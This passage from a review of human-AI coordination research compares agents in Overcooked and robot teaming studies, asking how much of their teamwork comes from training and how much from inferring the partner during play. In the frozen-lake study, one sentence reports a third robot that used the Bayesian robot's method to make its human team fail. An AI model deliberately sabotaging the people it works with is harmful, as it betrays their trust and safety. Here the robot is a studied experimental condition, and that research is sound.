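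Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, draw this distinction for cooperative games in general. A driver needs to know which side of the road others use, but can coordinate perfectly without knowing exactly how they accelerate. Lauffer and colleagues give an efficient way to compute which facts about a partner matter, and apply it to Overcooked.

### Training gains and updating gains

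An agent may do well with strangers because it practised with suitable partners or because it learns about each stranger during play. In the example, an agent that practised only with partners who share one habit always matches that habit, and earns 5 on average across the whole population. Practising with partners of both habits teaches it the safe action, which raises its average to 7. Updating on the partner's actions can then add at most 3. If the safe action earned 9.5 instead of 7, better practice would add 4.5 and updating at most 0.5.

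Let J be the average score with new partners. The difference between an agent with narrow practice and no memory and an agent with broad practice and a memory is then

$$J_{\text{broad, memory}} - J_{\text{narrow}} = \big(J_{\text{broad}} - J_{\text{narrow}}\big) + \big(J_{\text{broad, memory}} - J_{\text{broad}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the gain from training, and the second is the gain from updating. To measure them separately, an experiment needs an agent with broad practice but no memory, and few experiments include one.

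### One policy for many partners

If most of the gain comes from training, a designer can skip explicit inference and train one policy that suits many partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) do this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They train 32 agents through self-play, each from different random starting weights, and save every agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. The early versions play like beginners and the late ones like experts, and the separate training runs settle on different conventions, such as which way to step aside. A new agent then trains with all the saved versions and has to adapt to them because they no longer learn.

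With human proxies, FCP's teams delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with the fully trained versions of its partners. With untrained partners, which acted more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. FCP also did better with human proxies than an agent that had practised with a behaviour-cloned model of people. In a study with 114 people, FCP scored significantly higher than that agent and two others trained without human data, and participants strongly preferred playing with FCP.

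Strouse and colleagues gave all these agents the same network design, so the differences come from the training partners. However, the design included a recurrent memory, and training with varied partners can reward an agent for using that memory to tell them apart. FCP has no explicit posterior, but it may still update an implicit estimate of its partner's policy during the game.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) offers some evidence that inference improves teamwork. Recurrent agents that had practised with partners of varying competence delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents that had practised with a single partner. A baseline without memory delivered 1.08. The gap between this baseline and the recurrent agents probably overstates how much remembering the partner helps, because the agents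 saw the kitchen only from their own position and may also have needed memory to keep track of it.

A robust policy depends on the partners its designer thought to include. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that this population of partners needs enough variety to cover real people, but not so much that cooperation becomes impossible. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), FCP did worse when the researchers changed the procedure that generated the partners, but agents that had practised with partners subject to human-like limits on perception and movement did not. The researchers had not yet tested these agents with people. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, instead train the agent in virtual versions of the task with some states blocked, which exposes it to many kinds of poor partner.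 They report strong results with people.

Varying the kitchen as well as the partner produced one of the best recent results. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* presents Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which applies FCP's training method across thousands of randomly generated layouts. In a study with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, CECP scored significantly higher than five other agents, even though four of them had trained specifically for those layouts and CECP had never trained on either. One of the four was PACE, which earns extra reward during training for identifying its partner. CECP's higher score shows that rewarding identification doesn't guarantee the best teamwork, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the reward helped PACE.

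CECP also involves inference, since it has a recurrent memory and trains partly by predicting the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered its scores with unfamiliar AI partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also combines varied partners with inference, using networks that estimate the state of a partner the agent can't fully observe.

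### Practising with the Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan ran an experiment that nearly separates the two gains. They trained agents to cooperate with simulated partners on Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Some agents practised with the single policy that Boltzmann rationality implies, and others practised with a new policy each episode, drawn from the BPD, which favours policies with high expected return. The researchers then paired every agent with human proxies.

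The agents that had practised with the BPD scored higher than the Boltzmann-trained agents on all three layouts. Their scores approached those of agents that had practised with a behaviour-cloned model of people, which needs human data from the same kitchen. One version of the BPD-trained agent saw only the current state of the game, so it couldn't learn from its partner's earlier actions. Its lead over the Boltzmann-trained agent therefore came entirely from training.

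Another version had a memory of the partner's actions and did about as well as the version without one. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that this may be more because such policies are hard to train than because they can't adapt using the BPD. When they trained a policy with memory directly, it performed poorly. They then gave the agent an extra input, the internal memory of a recurrent network that had already learned to predict BPD partners. Training became much more stable, but was still slow enough that they doubled the number of rounds.

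This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The extra input already summarised the partner's behaviour, so the agent only had to learn how to use it. Alternatively, the best replies to different partners may have differed too little for the summary to matter, as when the safe action earns 9.5. The agent can also recognise a habit from the current state, without any memory. For example, it can see which way a cook is going when the cook is halfway round the ring with an onion.

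The choice of test partner may also have hidden a benefit. Each human proxy learned from the pooled recordings of several players and chose its actions from the current state alone. If half of those players circled clockwise and half anticlockwise, their proxy might do each about half the time. An agent with memory would then find no individual habit in the proxy, although it might have found one in any of the original players.

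Testing an agent that receives its partner's latent vector as an input would help decide between these explanations. If it scored no higher with BPD partners than the agent without memory, knowing the partner would have little value in these kitchens. If it scored much higher, the problem would be in learning the inference or using it.

### Acting on a belief in time

A correct inference also doesn't help if the agent is still committed to an earlier choice and doesn't act on it. Agents that plan with a language model usually choose a skill, such as washing plates, and carry it out over many steps. If the partner starts washing plates too, the agent may notice but keep going anyway. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* addresses this with BayesBeliefAgent, which keeps a posterior over the partner's current skill and uses it to decide when to interrupt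 the skill it is carrying out.

BayesBeliefAgent prompts its language model for a new plan when the partner's recent actions have a probability below 0.04 under the leading skill. To avoid reacting to noise, it prompts the model only if that skill has led for at least three updates with a posterior of at least 0.65. After interrupting a plan, it waits at least six steps before interrupting again.

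The researchers tested it in a burrito-making version of Overcooked with 12 simulated partners, each with its own preferences for jobs in logistics, cooking or fetching ingredients. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that also infers its partner's intention but doesn't interrupt a skill just because the partner has changed plans. Their main measure was the *belief-action gap*, how often an agent that correctly estimates its partner's skill still chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement it.

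| Layout and agent | Partner's skill inferred correctly | Belief-action gap | Both players on the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Open, ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Ring, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Ring, ProAgent | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Forced Coordination, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Forced Coordination, ProAgent | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

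The two agents inferred the partner's skill almost equally well, so BayesBeliefAgent's advantage came from how it used the estimate. The gap is an imperfect measure, though, because the researchers decided in advance which skills complement each other and used the same list throughout the game. Helping with the partner's job therefore always counts as a mistake, even when the job needs two people.

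The researchers then removed parts of the agent. One version used the posterior to trigger interruptions but didn't show it to the language model. Another included it in the prompt but never interrupted a skill. The table gives average rewards, including those of two agents trained by reinforcement learning, TALENTS and GAMMA.

| Layout and partners | Full agent | Interruptions only | Prompt only | No posterior | TALENTS | GAMMA |
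|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 | 1,212 | 1,189 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 | 398 | 360 |
| Open, ingredients | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 | 1,101 | 692 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 | 1,019 | 1,124 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 | 935 | 649 |
| Ring, ingredients | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 | 1,237 | 864 |

Interruptions generally helped more than the prompt did. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward between the full agent and the prompt-only version excluded zero in only two settings, Open with logistics partners and Open with ingredient partners. The evidence for a smaller belief-action gap was stronger, with intervals that excluded zero in five of seven comparisons. On Forced Coordination, every version had an average reward below 20, compared with more than 200 on the other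 two layouts.

Simpler triggers for replanning earned similar rewards but made the agent replan far more often. In the Open layout with logistics partners, BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself to replan about twice per game and earned 1,533. Replanning every ten steps earned 1,490 with 43 replans. Replanning whenever the partner finished a skill or held a relevant item earned 1,510 with 169 replans, and letting another language model decide earned 1,480 with 119. With cooking partners, replanning every ten steps earned 515, well above BayesBeliefAgent's 337. All these versions had the posterior in their prompts, so the comparison tests only its use as a trigger. As a trigger, the posterior mainly reduces calls to the language model, which matters because the partner doesn't wait while the agent replans.

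The learned agents TALENTS and GAMMA both scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine settings, including all three on Forced Coordination. The researchers attribute the gap to the language model's planning. BayesBeliefAgent used GPT-4o in these tests, and switching to GPT-5.2 raised the reward in three of the six Open and Ring settings but lowered it in the other three. More capable models have appeared since, so planning may now be less of a bottleneck. The researchers leave tests with human partners to future work.

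### Evidence from people

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, a language model writes the agent's policy before play as two sets of if-then rules. One set predicts the partner's next job, mostly from what the partner is holding and has just done. The other chooses the agent's own job. The researchers compared the full agent with a version whose action rules didn't use the prediction, and with one whose language model wrote no prediction rules.

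With AI partners, the agent with no prediction scored lowest in all ten combinations of layout and starting position. It averaged 145, compared with 154 for the full agent and 155 for a version that wrote prediction rules but didn't use them. The gain of about half a soup per game therefore came from having the language model write rules for predicting the partner along with the policy, which is closer to a gain from training than from updating predictions during play. The researchers suggest that explicit predictions may be less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret.

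With people, the full agent did best (described in the first section), so using the prediction during play seems to have helped. But the study had only 20 volunteers, nearly all new to Overcooked, and the agent used the same prediction rules for everyone. The rules predict that someone holding an onion will take it to a pot, but don't account for one volunteer's preference for fetching onions. The study supports predicting a partner's next step, which an agent can do without keeping a posterior over the partner's policy.

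*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested an explicit posterior with people. A person steers a robot across a frozen lake with holes and hidden slippery squares. Fog makes the slippery squares harder for the person to spot, and the robot also makes mistakes. The robot can carry out each move, block it or replace it, and can explain why it intervened. The person can then accept or oppose the robot's decision.

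The robot keeps a posterior over how likely the person is to comply and updates it after each response. It simulates many continuations, drawing the person's responses from this posterior, and chooses the intervention with the best expected result. Blocking a dangerous move helps little if the person is likely to insist on it.

In an earlier study with 29 people, teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked that robot least and preferred one that blocked moves and explained why. In the main study, 25 people played two rounds with each of three robots. Teams with the Bayesian robot scored significantly higher than teams with a robot that followed a fixed rule (p < .001), and 68% of participants liked the Bayesian robot best. The third robot successfully used the Bayesian robot's method to make the team fail.

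These results support the whole system but don't isolate the effect of the updating. The fixed-rule robot looked only a short way ahead, so the Bayesian robot may have performed better because it planned better. Natarajan and colleagues' robot did better than a similar planner with no model of the person, especially with less expert users, but the users were simulated. The missing comparison is with a robot that has the same planner but a fixed estimate of how often people comply.

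### When people want different things

Updating should help most when no single action suits everyone. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks such as loading a dishwasher, where one person may sort by size and another by material. The person hands over an object, the robot chooses a place for it, and the person corrects any mistake. A placement that doesn't match the person's preference is wrong, so the robot has no safe default.

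Their method, BLR-HAC, first trains a transformer on 1,000 simulated preferences. The transformer outputs a table of weights θ that scores every possible placement, and a much simpler model then adjusts the table after each correction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\phi(\text{object}, \text{corrected place}) - \phi(\text{object}, \text{robot's place})\big]$$

Here φ encodes an object and its place, and α is the learning rate. The update raises the score of the place the person chose and lowers the score of the robot's choice. If the two choices match, the terms cancel and nothing changes. The result is a single running estimate, which, unlike a posterior, doesn't record how uncertain the robot is.

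Before any of these updates, the pretrained transformer placed 77% of objects correctly with five objects and five places, and 41% with 25 of each. A simple linear model trained on the same data placed 67% and 29% correctly. These differences come mostly from training, although the transformer could also use up to 50 recent steps as input.

Newman and colleagues then followed each simulated user for 20 episodes. Accuracy rose as the updates accumulated, which is an updating gain. Pretraining still mattered in the larger tasks, where a linear model without it did not catch up within the 20 episodes. BLR-HAC did about as well as a transformer that retrained between episodes, with far less computation. In the largest task, each BLR-HAC update took about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 400 million for the transformer.

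When the user's preference changed without warning after ten episodes, BLR-HAC's accuracy fell the least, but the retrained transformer recovered faster in the largest task. All the users were simulated and corrected every mistake immediately, so the experiment shows how much updating can help when feedback is unusually clear.
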